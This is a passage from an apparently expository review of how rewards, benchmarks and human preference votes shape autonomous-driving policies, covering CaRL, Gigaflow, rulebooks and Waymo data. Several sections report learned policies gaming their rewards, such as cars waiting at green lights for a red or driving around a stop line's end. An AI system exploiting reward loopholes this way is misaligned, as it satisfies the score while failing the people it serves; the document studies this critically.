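Compared with using the reward alone, limiting everyone's risk cut the risk to others by about four fifths and also made the ego vehicle safer. In one scene, the reward-only car tried to squeeze past a cyclist on a two-way road with congested oncoming traffic, while the car that limited everyone's risk stayed behind the cyclist. The advantage over the car that limited only its own risk is less certain, because the scores for risk to others, 0.071 ± 0.074 and 0.099 ± 0.070, overlap heavily. Under the loosest limit, the car that limited only its own risk was safer for its own occupants. Li and Okhrin don't report trip times, so it is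 unclear how much time the car lost by reducing risk.

The experiment also provides little evidence about hidden children. Li and Okhrin assume a perception system that accurately reports the surrounding road users. The risk calculation uses the recorded future paths of pedestrians and cyclists, with some noise added, so training relies on information about where a pedestrian will go that no real car could have.

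The collision penalties are hard to defend on their own. The penalty for hitting a person is only 1.5 times the penalty for hitting a vehicle, at any speed. Based on these penalties alone, a 60 per cent chance of hitting a cyclist (9 points on average) is better than certain contact with a parked car (10 points). Swerving onto an empty sidewalk carries the same 15-point penalty as hitting a child. In the money example, hitting a child at 13.7 miles an hour costs about $272,000. If hitting a parked car at that speed costs $10,000, the ratio is about 27 rather than 1.5.

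The penalties look even smaller next to the reward for speed. The car earns up to 0.7 points per step, or 7 points a second if a step is a tenth of a second, as in the simulator. At that rate, the car makes up the penalty for hitting a pedestrian in just over two seconds. A car that drives for ten seconds and hits someone scores about 55, while a parked car scores zero, so the reward also fails the ranking check from the 2021 survey.

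The limit on risk has to make up for this. In the four scenes Li and Okhrin describe in detail, the reward-only car collided in two, while the car with the full limit didn't collide in any. They say designers could protect vulnerable road users further by giving them more weight in the risk cost. Correcting the penalties in the reward would also make sense, since the algorithm goes back to maximising that reward once the risk is within the limit.

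### What Waymo's fleet record can show

Driverless cars already on the road seem to do much better than such a reward would suggest. In September 2026, after 270 million driverless miles, Waymo (2026) reported 93 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers would have had, 86 per cent fewer involving cyclists and 82 per cent fewer involving motorcyclists. In an earlier journal paper covering 56.7 million miles, Waymo had reported reductions of 92, 82 and 82 per cent for the same groups, so the advantage has lasted as the fleet has grown.

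Waymo's June 2026 analysis covers more than 220 million miles up to March. It reports 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers and 82 per cent fewer with any reported injury, whoever was at fault (Waymo, 2026). In *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*, Alvarez (2026) gives these reductions as 45 fewer serious crashes and 707 fewer injury crashes. That implies about 48 expected serious crashes and only three actual ones. Because three is such a small count, it is compatible with any reduction between about 82 and 99 per cent if crashes occur independently, even before allowing for errors in the human benchmark. The results still strongly favour Waymo.

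Analysts object that the data come only from urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates call the data incomplete. Waymo also produces the comparison itself, although Quartz notes that the research has passed peer review and that the company must report crashes to federal authorities.

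Total mileage is a poor guide to speed beside a school, just as it is to behaviour at stopped buses. When KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* appeared, federal records contained only two cases of a Waymo car making contact with a child, including the one in Santa Monica. Two cases are too few to calculate a useful rate. NHTSA has asked how many times each car has driven through a school zone, which would be a proper denominator for that rate. Counting injury crashes also gives an impact at 6 miles an hour the same weight as one at 14, although Waymo's main defence in Santa Monica rested on that difference.

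## Two large training runs in simulation

Serious crashes are rare on real roads, but a simulator can produce as many as a policy needs to learn from. Two research groups trained driving policies on far more simulated traffic than earlier projects used, and they handled the reward in nearly opposite ways. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) reduced the reward to a single objective, progress along the route. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) kept many objectives, drew their weights at random for each simulated driver and gave the policy those weights as an input. The second group built its system, Gigaflow, at Apple.

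Both groups report their results as benchmark scores, which contain value judgements of their own.

### How benchmarks score a drive

CARLA's driving score multiplies the share of the route that the car completes, RC, by a penalty factor for each infraction:

DS = RC × p₁ × p₂ × …

The factors depend on the type of infraction, and Jaeger and colleagues use 0.65 as the median. A car that finishes the route with one such infraction scores 65 out of 100, while a car that drives faultlessly but gets stuck halfway scores 50. A car that crashes can therefore score higher than one that stops. A second such infraction lowers the first car's score to 42, below that of the stuck car.

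The score also depends heavily on route length. A car that commits one infraction per kilometre scores 65 on a 1 km route and 1.3 on a 10 km route. On the longer route, it would score more than 8 by stopping after 2 km.

Jaeger and colleagues use this arithmetic to question a result reported for Think2Drive, an earlier system. Its paper reports a driving score of 56.8 on CARLA's "official" test routes and success in 84 per cent of individual traffic scenarios. CARLA's validation routes contain about 90 scenarios in a row. If each failure multiplies the score by 0.65, the expected score is 100 × (0.84 + 0.16 × 0.65)⁹⁰, or about 0.6 out of 100. They conclude that the reported score probably did not come from those routes in unmodified form.

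nuPlan, a benchmark based on recordings of real traffic, scores 15-second scenes differently. It takes a weighted average of progress, time to collision (how soon the car would hit something if nothing changed), compliance with the speed limit and comfort, in the ratio 5:5:4:2. It then multiplies the result by further scores for avoiding at-fault collisions, staying on the road, driving in the right direction and not getting stuck. An at-fault collision therefore reduces the whole score to zero.

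As Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out, the two benchmarks have conflicting rules for red lights. In CARLA, the penalty for running one is nearly as large as the penalty for hitting another vehicle. nuPlan has no penalty for running red lights but does penalise hard braking. If a light changes late, a car that brakes so hard that its comfort score drops to zero gets at most 14/16 of the points, or 87.5, while a car that drives through can still get 100.

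Some benchmarks ignore a violation if the recorded human committed it too, so they can miss rolling stops. If the human crossed a lane line in 50 of 1,000 scenes, and the car crosses one in 40 of those and in 10 others, this exemption lowers the car's failure rate from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. The exemption is fair where the human was driving around a parked truck, or where a map error misplaced the line. But because the check is yes-or-no, a car also passes if it spends five seconds in the oncoming lane in a scene where the human clipped the line by 10 centimetres. The benchmark also stops measuring lane keeping in the scenes where a rule and good driving are most likely to conflict.

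### A reward for progress alone

CaRL's reward at each step is

rₜ = RCₜ × Π pₜ − T

RCₜ is the percentage of the route that the car covers in that step, so a whole route is worth 100 points. Π pₜ is the product of the soft penalties, which are factors between 0 and 1 for violations such as speeding. A factor equals 1 while the car complies. Collisions, red-light violations and other major infractions end the drive, so the car loses the points it could still have earned. T is a deduction of 1 point if the drive ends with a collision or a red-light violation, and 0 otherwise.

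On a 1 km route, the car earns 1 point for every 10 metres. If, for illustration, the factor were 0.8 for speeding and 0.5 for a harsh manoeuvre, the car would earn 0.8 points for 10 metres driven too fast and 0.4 if it also manoeuvred harshly. A soft penalty can shrink the reward for moving but never makes it negative, so an untrained car has no reason to stand still. A car that has stopped in a bad place already earns nothing, so the penalty has no effect until it moves. Jaeger and colleagues therefore let some penalties continue for several steps.

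The design rules out one kind of loophole, since a car can't collect more than 100 points however it behaves. It also doesn't specify how to drive, such as which lane to use.

But this reward fails the ranking check that Knox and colleagues applied to earlier designs. A car that crashes halfway gets 50 − 1 = 49 points, and a parked car gets 0. On a 1 km route, any drive that covers more than 10 metres before crashing scores higher than staying parked. Jaeger and colleagues keep T small so that, early in training, the car isn't penalised for starting to drive. The reward also treats a red-light violation and a collision alike, so a car that could avoid hitting a pedestrian only by running a red light would gain nothing by doing so.

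Discounting adds a preference for speed that isn't in the formula. CaRL uses a discount factor of 0.99 with ten decisions a second in CARLA. A car travelling at 5 metres a second on a long stretch of a 1 km route earns 0.05 points per step, so its discounted future reward is about 5 points. Waiting one second reduces this by nearly a tenth, or 0.48 points. A car that collides loses the 5 points and has 1 more deducted. Even if waiting removes the risk entirely, going gives a higher expected reward whenever the chance of a collision is below about 8 per cent and no soft penalty applies. The trained car may drive more safely than that, but the main reward doesn't require it to.

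### Why the summed reward got stuck

Jaeger and colleagues compared their reward with that of Roach, a popular earlier system for CARLA. Roach adds up rewards for matching a desired speed, position and direction, which hand-written rules calculate at every step. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car gets the full reward for speed. Lights in CARLA are red for long periods and green for short ones. Some of the cars learned to wait at green lights for the next red. Most eventually stopped doing this, but still slowed down as they approached a green light.

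The main comparison is between mini-batch sizes, meaning the number of recorded moments that the algorithm averages over before each adjustment of the network. Large mini-batches let many simulators run in parallel, so training can use far more data. They also make the adjustments less random, which may make it harder for the algorithm to leave a mediocre solution. The table gives driving scores, averaged over five training runs, on longest6 v2, a set of 36 routes in CARLA.

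| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach, summed terms | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL, progress with penalties | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With the larger mini-batch, cars trained with Roach's reward stood still on many routes, because standing still earned good position and direction rewards. CaRL's reward did better with the larger mini-batch than with the small one. The drop from 34 to 2 is strong evidence that Roach's reward scales badly. The evidence that CaRL's reward is better at its best setting is weaker, since the ranges 38 ± 3 and 34 ± 7 overlap. The experiment also tested only one summed reward.

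Jaeger and colleagues then trained CaRL on 300 million steps with a mini-batch of 16,384, which took a week on eight processors.

| System | Method | Driving score | Route completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | Hand-written rules | 73 | 100% |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 64 | 82% |
| PlanT | Imitation of PDM-Lite | 62 | 96% |
| Roach | Reinforcement learning | 22 | 77% |
| Think2Drive | Reinforcement learning | 7 | 39% |

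The reward accounts for only part of CaRL's 42-point lead over Roach. Better training settings alone had raised Roach from 22 to about 34 points, and CaRL also had 30 times as much data and a wider view of the road. CaRL's remaining failures include missed motorway exits. PDM-Lite won with the help of information no real car would have, because the benchmark supplies the type of each upcoming dangerous scenario.

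On nuPlan, CaRL scored 91.3 when the other vehicles followed their recorded paths and 90.6 when they reacted to the car. The rule-based PDM-Closed scored slightly higher, at 92.8 and 92.1. CaRL needed a constant bonus for every step because nuPlan scenes continue after the car has finished its route.

Jaeger and colleagues beat both of those scores by going back to a summed reward, which added time to collision, speed and comfort to progress in nuPlan's own ratio. This version scored 93.9 and 93.1, but it also had twice as much training data, so the sum may not explain all of the improvement. In CARLA, the same kind of reward did worse in preliminary tests. A stationary car risks nothing and still earns 11 of the 16 parts of the reward, missing only those for progress. In nuPlan, the car starts each scene at the human driver's speed, and recorded traffic may run into it if it stops, so it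 doesn't learn to stand still. Whether a summed reward works therefore depends partly on how the simulator starts a scene.

### Gigaflow and its random weights

Gigaflow trains by self-play. One network with six million parameters controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian in the simulation, so the traffic becomes more capable as the network learns. Each agent gets a reward for reaching its goal, avoiding collisions and staying centred in its lane and aligned with it. It loses points for running red lights or stop signs and for exceeding limits on acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).

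The weights w on these terms differ from agent to agent. As with the cautious and assertive profiles described earlier, the policy receives them as an input, and training maximises

J(π) = E_w [ E[ Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ] ]

The outer average is over the random draws of the weights. For each draw, the reward is an ordinary weighted sum. Some agents drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. An agent can't see the weights of the agents around it, so even a cautious one has to learn to cope with reckless drivers.

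A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, on altered versions of eight artificial maps. It takes less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the stated rate of under $5 per million kilometres, the run costs less than $8,000.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy on three benchmarks without further training. In nuPlan with reactive traffic it scored 93.8, compared with 92.1 for PDM-Closed. On three sets of CARLA routes it scored between 92 and 99, although these older routes have slower traffic than the ones CaRL drove. In Waymax, a simulator based on Waymo's recordings, it collided in 187 of 44,097 scenes. They judged only five of those collisions to be both avoidable and the policy's fault, and published videos of the failures so others can check. Jaeger and colleagues object that the route information in such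 Waymax tests can reveal which lane the human driver chose.

In a separate test, Gigaflow's agents drove an average of more than 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years, between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, and the figure was as low as 24,800 in a San Francisco study that counted crashes of any kind. But every other road user in the simulation was a copy of the same policy, with its weights set to prioritise safety, and the researchers had reduced the random disturbances used in training. The result shows that such agents rarely hit each other, but it doesn't predict how often one would crash among people.

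A user can change the driving style after training by entering different weights. With a lower weight on red lights, for example, the policy becomes more likely to run them. Jaeger and colleagues consider this an inefficient way to get one good driver, because the network has to learn many styles and somebody then has to tune the weights. Their best nuPlan version came within a point of Gigaflow's score with a thousandth of the training samples. The total amount of computing was similar, though, because Gigaflow's simulator is much faster.

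### An attempt to repeat it in Tartu

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried Gigaflow's approach on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to put a trained policy in a real car. Their main reward terms show how large the differences between agents can be.

| Event | Reward | Range of the weight C |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint | 0.25 | Fixed |
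| Hitting a vehicle at v metres a second | −C(1 + 0.1v) | 0 to 1 |
| Hitting the edge of the road at v metres a second | −C(1 + 0.1v) | 0 to 1 |
| Crossing the stop line on red | −C | 0 to 1 |
| Accelerating, braking or cornering harder than 3 m/s² | −C per step | 0 to 0.01 |

Smaller terms reward lane position, direction and movement. Waypoints are about five seconds apart. With the highest weight, a collision at 10 metres a second subtracts 2 points, as much as the car earns from eight waypoints, or about 40 seconds of driving, and it ends the drive. With a weight of 0.1, the same collision subtracts 0.2 points, less than the car earns from one waypoint, and the car may continue driving.

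The policies did much worse than Gigaflow. The better of the two at avoiding collisions scored between 17 and 29 on the CARLA routes. It had a network about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and only 57 years of simulated driving. Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 110 of its red-light violations. Most happened because CARLA defines the violation differently from their training simulator. In 16 per cent, however, the car exploited a loophole in the training simulator, which drew the stop line only across the lane entering the intersection. The car moved into the oncoming lane and drove around the end of the line.

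The reward contained no penalty for passing a stop line without yielding, and the policy did not learn to yield at stop lines. In 63 tests, one vehicle approached from a side road with a stop line and another from the main road, timed to collide if neither slowed. They never collided, but the vehicle on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of the tests. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed which vehicle yielded in only one test.

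The car stopped for 39 per cent of pedestrians waiting at crosswalks. When a pedestrian was already crossing, it drove in front of them in 15 per cent of cases and usually passed behind them in the rest. Passing behind a person avoids a collision but can still frighten them, and the reward has no term for that.

The random weights did make vehicles drive differently. Vehicles with a collision weight below 0.1 were involved in 49 per cent of all collisions, although only 19 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of vehicles would include one. The weight on hitting the road edge, however, made no visible difference above 0.25. Designers therefore have to measure how changing a weight affects driving, because they can't infer it from the change in reward.

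### Letting the passenger choose the reward

In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026) switch the reward when a passenger asks the car to go faster, drive more comfortably or stop. A language model converts the spoken request into one of these commands and asks the passenger to confirm it. Two separately trained policies handle fast and comfortable driving, and both obey the stop command.

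The fast and comfort rewards share a 50-point penalty for a collision and a 10-point penalty for speeding, running a red light or failing to yield at a pedestrian crossing. Below the speed limit, the car earns 3v/v_lim per one-second step in fast mode, where v is its speed and v_lim is the limit, and half that in comfort mode. Fast mode also gives twice as much weight to keeping a typical human following distance. Comfort mode subtracts the square of the jerk. A passenger can therefore change the balance between speed and comfort without changing the penalties for endangering others.

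Even so, the two modes balance safety and progress differently. The collision penalty cancels the reward from about 17 seconds of driving at the speed limit in fast mode and 33 seconds in comfort mode. Stopping correctly for a red light earns 2 points. If the car gets these points at every step, a car in comfort mode earns more stopped at the light than driving at the speed limit on an empty road, where it gets 1.5. Roach's cars learned to wait for red lights because of the same incentive, though Braoui and colleagues do not report such behaviour.

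The stop command replaces the whole reward with 2 points per step for standing still, 0 for braking and −50 for keeping speed or accelerating. This formula has no collision term, so the reward doesn't depend on whether another vehicle is close behind or whether the car will come to rest on a crossing.

Each policy drove 25 test trips in a traffic simulator without a collision. The fast policy averaged 4.5 metres a second and the comfortable one 4.4, but the comfortable one kept about twice the time gap to the vehicle ahead. Even a policy that collided on 11 per cent of trips would complete 25 trips without a collision about one time in twenty. The road had a single lane in each direction, and the car could not steer around anything.

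The language model classified 32 of 33 requests correctly. It classified the other, a request to stop, as a request for comfort. The confirmation step lets the passenger correct such an error, but it also delays an emergency stop.

### What simulated traffic leaves out

Cars trained against copies of themselves can come to depend on cooperation. In some of the Tartu policies' CARLA tests, the car pulled out to pass a vehicle while another came towards it. The car and the oncoming vehicle braked in time, but then neither moved again. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained only to maximise reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate with people. It adds a model of human driving as a second source of reward. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) also combines self-play with a small amount of human driving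 data.

Replaying recorded traffic has the opposite weakness, because the other vehicles don't respond at all. Jaeger and colleagues cite Lu and colleagues' reward, which didn't reward progress. In responsive traffic, the best policy under that reward alone would be to stay parked, but in recorded traffic a parked car gets hit from behind, so it has to drive. Simulated drivers that do respond may not respond as people would. In nuPlan, the human driver's own recorded path scores 93.5 among recorded vehicles and 80.3 among simulated ones.

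*SHRED* (2026) notes that Gigaflow's pedestrians and cyclists move by the same equations as its cars. A simulated pedestrian that moves like a car cannot suddenly step sideways, so a policy may learn to pass real people too closely. *SHRED* instead gives each type of road user its own movement, rewards and goals. *TerraZero* (2026) makes a similar criticism of Gigaflow's road users and adds that Gigaflow trained entirely on artificial maps.

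Both large runs also give the policy the positions of nearby road users directly, without cameras. Gigaflow adds noise to these positions and hides some of them, but *Pictura* (2026) objects that hardly any sensors on a real car could supply such information, and instead trains from a simplified camera view of the scene. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) also uses images, and replaces reinforcement learning with DAgger, a form of imitation learning in which a teacher shows the right action in situations that the learner's own actions have led to.

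A larger run doesn't help with events missing from the simulator. Jaeger and colleagues wrote a program to place roadworks, opening car doors and emergency vehicles along CaRL's training routes, because self-play cannot yet generate them. Gigaflow's agents observe only the road, stop lines, traffic lights and each other. They can't observe an officer's raised palm or a school bus's stop arm, so no choice of reward weights could teach them to obey either.

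### Who sets the weights

A policy that accepts any weights postpones the choice of weights until someone uses the car. Sisask and colleagues set nearly all their weights to the maximum for testing. This is not necessarily the safest setting, because only the ratios between the terms affect which policy is best. With these weights, a red-light violation is worth four waypoints and a collision at 10 metres a second is worth eight. A developer who instead tunes the weights for the highest benchmark score adopts the values of whoever designed the benchmark, which would mean one policy on red lights for CARLA and another for nuPlan.

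Choosing the weights after training still has practical advantages. A city could ask to see several settings on the same street before choosing one, and the developer would not have to train a new policy for each. The weights could also change near a school at drop-off time.

This flexibility also creates a risk, because Gigaflow's network can drive recklessly or cautiously depending on the reward weights it is given. A company that put such a policy in a car would have to restrict the weights that passengers and its own software could enter, and test the driving throughout the permitted range.

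## Asking people which manoeuvre is better

A designer can show people two ways of driving through the same scene and ask which is better, instead of choosing weights or priorities by hand. Most people find this easier than saying how many seconds of delay they would accept to avoid frightening a cyclist. With enough answers, a program can find the weights that best explain them, or check how often an expert ranking agrees with the answers.

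### From votes to weights

The usual starting point is a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each trajectory a score s and assumes that the probability of someone choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. If eight of ten people choose A, the best-fitting score difference is ln(8/2), or about 1.39.

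To get a reward from this, the designer writes each score as a weighted sum of violations, s = −(w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …), and fits the weights. In the example of the double-parked truck, the wide pass goes 0.6 metres further over the line than the narrow one, which comes 0.6 metres too close to the truck. If eight of ten people choose the wide pass, then

0.6 w_clearance − 0.6 w_line = 1.39

One pair cannot determine two weights. Suppose both trajectories in a second pair leave full clearance, but one goes a metre further over the line, and seven of ten people choose the one that crosses less. Then w_line is ln(7/3), or 0.85, and the first pair gives a w_clearance of 3.16. A metre of missing clearance therefore counts as much as 3.7 metres across the line.

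These weights reflect how many people agree on which trajectory is better, not how bad the worse one is. A ten-to-nil vote for a smoother lane change counts the same as a ten-to-nil vote against hitting a child. In both cases the best-fitting difference in reward is infinite, so programs usually penalise large weights to keep them finite. The weight on collisions then depends partly on that penalty and on how many collisions the data contain.

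Many newer systems train without a reward. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, describes methods that train the policy directly on pairs of trajectories, making the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. According to the survey, the results depend critically on how informative the pairs are and how well they reflect what people want.

### Sixty-five annotators and 1,682 pairs

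For *The Reasonable Crowd*, a 2021 study at Motional, Helou, Dusi and colleagues built 92 simulated traffic scenarios and 576 drives through them. Annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, watched two videos of the same scenario and picked the more reasonable driving. Each annotator needed a good record on the site, more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America, and a passing score on a test with easy pairs. Sixty-five people cast 40,560 votes on 1,682 pairs, about 24 per pair.

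The Bradley–Terry model turned the votes into one label for each pair. The median annotator agreed with these labels 84.1 per cent of the time, which gives a rough idea of what a good model can achieve. More than 90 per cent of the annotators voted the same way on 763 pairs, but the split was 60 to 40 or closer on 180.

Helou and colleagues then tested how well different models could predict the labels from violation scores on 14 rules, such as those on collisions, clearance and speed. One model was a rulebook written by people who had not seen the votes. It could not rank 118 of the pairs, so a small decision tree trained on the votes decided those. The other models learned entirely from the votes. Logistic regression fits a weighted sum, as in the example above, and a random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees. The table gives the percentage of labels each model predicted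 correctly in scenarios it had not trained on.

| Model | All pairs | Most disputed pairs | Near-unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 82.3 | 60.9 | 93.3 |
| Logistic regression | 79.1 | 54.3 | 90.4 |
| Expert rulebook with decision tree | 78.4 | 57.4 | 86.8 |

Disagreement between people explains the low figures for disputed pairs, but not the rulebook's errors where people nearly all agreed. When more than 90 per cent of the annotators preferred the same manoeuvre, the rulebook ranked the other one higher in about one pair in eight. Those cases make up roughly a quarter of its errors.

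Some of the errors pointed to faults in the rules. In one pair, all 14 annotators rejected a lane change that kept the car away from pedestrians who were not on the road, so the required clearance may have been too large. In another, 33 of 34 chose the drive that broke the rule on clearance from pedestrians in the road more severely, because the car went much faster in the other drive. Helou and colleagues concluded that the required clearance should rise more steeply with speed. They also found that the rulebook needed rules for comfort and for yielding at crosswalks.

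### Nineteen rules in seven groups

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer rulebook on the same votes. It has 19 rules, each with a formula for its violation score. Because there are more than 10³⁵ ways to rank 19 rules, the paper sorts them into seven groups and ranks the groups. A user can then adapt the rulebook by moving a whole group. For an ambulance on duty, for example, the user can rank progress above the rules about keeping to the correct part of the road.

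The rulebook's default order starts with safety-critical rules, followed by road compliance, safety-enhancing rules, social interpretability (behaving predictably) and precautionary measures. Chang and colleagues left progress and passenger comfort out of the test because the dataset was limited. The rulebook agreed with 80.9 per cent of the labels, compared with 82.3 per cent for the random forest. Results varied by about 2 points between test runs, so the gap may be due to chance. Tuning the rules' thresholds and testing on separate data raised agreement to 81.8 per cent.

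A ranking written by hand does about as well as a model trained on the votes, which is impressive. Chang and colleagues say they designed the ranking independently of the dataset, but they took some of their rules from the 2021 study. Wongpiromsarn also worked on both papers, so lessons from the votes may have influenced the design.

Chang and colleagues grade driving software by adding up an error value. Each rule the car breaks adds 2^m, where m is the number of rules ranked below it. In their four-rule example, the weights from top to bottom are 8, 4, 1 and 1. A car that collides and breaks the lowest-ranked rule on right-hand clearance gets 8 + 1 = 9. A collision alone outweighs the other three rules together, which total 6. Powers of two therefore let a weighted sum reproduce a strict priority. But the error value ignores how badly the car broke each rule.

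They tried the measure on two simulated drivers, a rule-based planner and a policy trained with reinforcement learning. In near-accident scenarios without pedestrians or cyclists, both broke at least one rule in more than 96 per cent of runs. But the planner's average error value was 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 for the learned policy, because the planner broke more rules or more important ones.

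### A separate ranking for each scenario

Chang and colleagues also let the ranking change between scenarios. They kept the safety-critical group at the top, and an algorithm swapped the other groups whenever that improved agreement with the votes. Agreement rose from about 81 to 86 per cent, which they take as confirmation that people's priorities depend on context.

The 86 per cent figure is weak evidence for this, because the algorithm tunes each ranking on the same labels used to score it. The paper's appendix describes no held-out set for this step. The four movable groups have 24 possible orders, and a scenario has about 18 labelled pairs on average. Since the algorithm starts from the default order and accepts only improvements, its score could not have fallen even if people had voted at random. The gain is also about 84 pairs, or less than one per scenario.

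One scenario gives a better reason to think that context matters. When several pedestrians come close to the car, the default ranking favours a lane change because it places clearance above predictability. Most annotators preferred the car to hold its course, and the tuned ranking puts predictability first. Chang and colleagues point out that the pedestrians caused the lack of clearance, and suggest that a rulebook should distinguish between violations that the car causes and those that others cause.

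This resembles nuTonomy's ranking of collisions by fault, and it makes sense for clearance because people can walk around a slow car more easily if it doesn't swerve. Extending the idea to collisions would be dangerous. The girl in Santa Monica ran in front of the Waymo car, so a rule that excused violations started by pedestrians would have given the car no incentive to slow down beforehand.

Hindsight may also have affected the votes. The simulated pedestrians followed fixed paths, and the annotators watched each drive to the end. A lane change looks unnecessary to someone who has seen that nobody stepped in front of the car, but the car has to choose a manoeuvre before the outcome is clear.

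### Small changes to a formula

A rule such as "keep clear of other vehicles" can have several reasonable formulas. Chang and colleagues normally score it by the largest shortfall in clearance during the drive. An alternative formula adds up the shortfalls from all time steps. Suppose one car comes 40 centimetres too close for a single step, and another comes 15 centimetres too close for five steps. The second car does better under the first formula (15 against 40) but worse under the alternative (75 against 40).

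They changed one formula at a time and compared the results with the original rulebook on all 1,682 pairs.

| Change | Agreement with people | Verdicts changed | Deciding rule changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.97% | – | – |
| Add up clearance shortfalls | 80.92% | 6 | 1 |
| Sort vehicles into front, left and right by the car's heading, not its future path | 81.63% | 23 | 251 |
| Check only whether the car's centre is on the correct side of the road | 78.95% | 69 | 171 |

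The last change lets a car put nearly half its width into the oncoming lane without breaking the rule. It altered 4 per cent of the verdicts and lowered agreement by 2 points. Sorting vehicles by heading altered few verdicts and slightly improved agreement, but it changed the deciding rule in 15 per cent of the pairs. An investigator might therefore get a different explanation for the same manoeuvre depending on how a programmer had defined "left". This is a problem for rulebooks, because their main advantage over a random forest is that their decisions can be explained.

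Human choices can also expose faults in a benchmark's formula. *DriveCritic* (2025) collects pairs in which people often disagree with the score used by NAVSIM, a benchmark built from nuPlan's recordings. For example, human drivers who make little progress often have a good reason to be careful. *DriveJudge* (2026) uses 862 of these pairs to test an automated judge based on a vision-language model, which processes images and text. GPT-4 labelled the pairs and people verified the labels. The researchers removed ambiguous pairs, so accuracy on this set cannot be compared with the median annotator's 84 per cent in the Reasonable Crowd.

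### Scores from trained raters

Unlike a vote, a rating can show how much better one trajectory is than another. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Waymo dataset of 4,021 recorded scenes with rare events, such as animals on the road, a flooded street or a cyclist losing control. In one search of 6.4 million miles of driving, only about 0.03 per cent qualified.

For each scene, a model proposes up to 64 five-second trajectories. Software narrows these to a dozen or fewer, and trained raters pick three, including at least one good one. Each trajectory starts with 10 points. Raters deduct 2 for unsafe or illegal driving or for a late reaction, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. They may deduct more when a trajectory has several faults.

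This is another weighted sum, and its weights are odd. Under the published instructions, a trajectory whose only fault is a collision scores 8, the same as one that brakes unnecessarily and hesitates. That is above 6, which Xu and colleagues treat as the minimum for a safe and feasible trajectory. Raters may well be harsher in practice, but the instructions don't require them to be.

To grade a new trajectory, the benchmark compares it with the three rated ones after three and five seconds. Each comparison gives

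s × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

where s is the rating. The distance d is the larger of two ratios: the gap along the road divided by its tolerance, and the gap to the side divided by its tolerance. At higher speeds, the tolerances after three seconds are 4 metres along the road and 1 metre to the side. After five seconds they are 7.2 and 1.8 metres. The benchmark takes the best of the three comparisons at each time, averages the two results and raises anything below 4 to 4. A car that is 1.2 metres to the side of a 10-point trajectory after three seconds gets 10 × 0.1^0.2, or 6.3. If it is within the tolerance after five seconds, it gets 10 there and 8.2 overall.

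Because of the tolerances, a trajectory that causes a collision can still score highly. At 17 miles an hour, the tolerances along the road shrink to about 3.3 metres after three seconds and 5.9 metres after five. If raters give 10 points to a trajectory that stops 2 metres short of a pedestrian, one that stops 3 metres further on would hit her and still get 10. A car far from all three rated trajectories gets the minimum score of 4 whether it ends up on an empty shoulder or in oncoming traffic.

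The rater score still measures something that distance from the recorded human path does not. One system on Waymo's leaderboard stayed closer to the recorded paths than most of its competitors but got one of the lower rater scores. The human drivers score only 8.13 out of 10 on the scenes with published ratings.

### Training a car on rater scores

*Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) used the rater score as a reward. The team first trained a vision-language model to imitate 94 hours of driving, then applied reinforcement learning on the 479 scenes with published ratings. This raised the score on Waymo's hidden test set from 7.91 to 7.99. Poutine came first in Waymo's 2025 challenge, but its imitation-only version would also have won, so the ratings contributed little to the win.

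Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, got a larger gain at the carmaker Li Auto. The training method, which Poutine also used, generates K trajectories for a scene and gives each one an advantage:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average of R) / (standard deviation of R)

R is the rater score. Training makes trajectories with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. But a policy that has learned from one human drive per scene tends to generate K versions of the same manoeuvre, with nearly equal scores, so it has little to learn from. Lu, Huang and colleagues therefore made the policy generate two trajectories for each of eight intentions, such as turning left, changing lanes or slowing down.

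Lu, Huang and colleagues trained on 338 rated scenes and tested on 100 others. The score rose from 7.70 to 8.21, while versions with only one intention per scene peaked between 7.73 and 7.99 and then declined. The human drivers' score of 8.13 covers the whole rated set, so it isn't directly comparable with 8.21. The team also used the 100 test scenes to choose the best version of their policy, which makes 8.21 a somewhat optimistic estimate.

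The benchmark checks a trajectory at only two moments, so the trajectory can wander between them without losing points. A policy can also learn to aim for whichever highly rated trajectory is easiest to match. To guard against both loopholes, they checked the position every second during training and averaged over the rated trajectories, giving more weight to those with higher ratings. In one version with a single intention, the score on the training scenes kept rising while the score on the test scenes fell.

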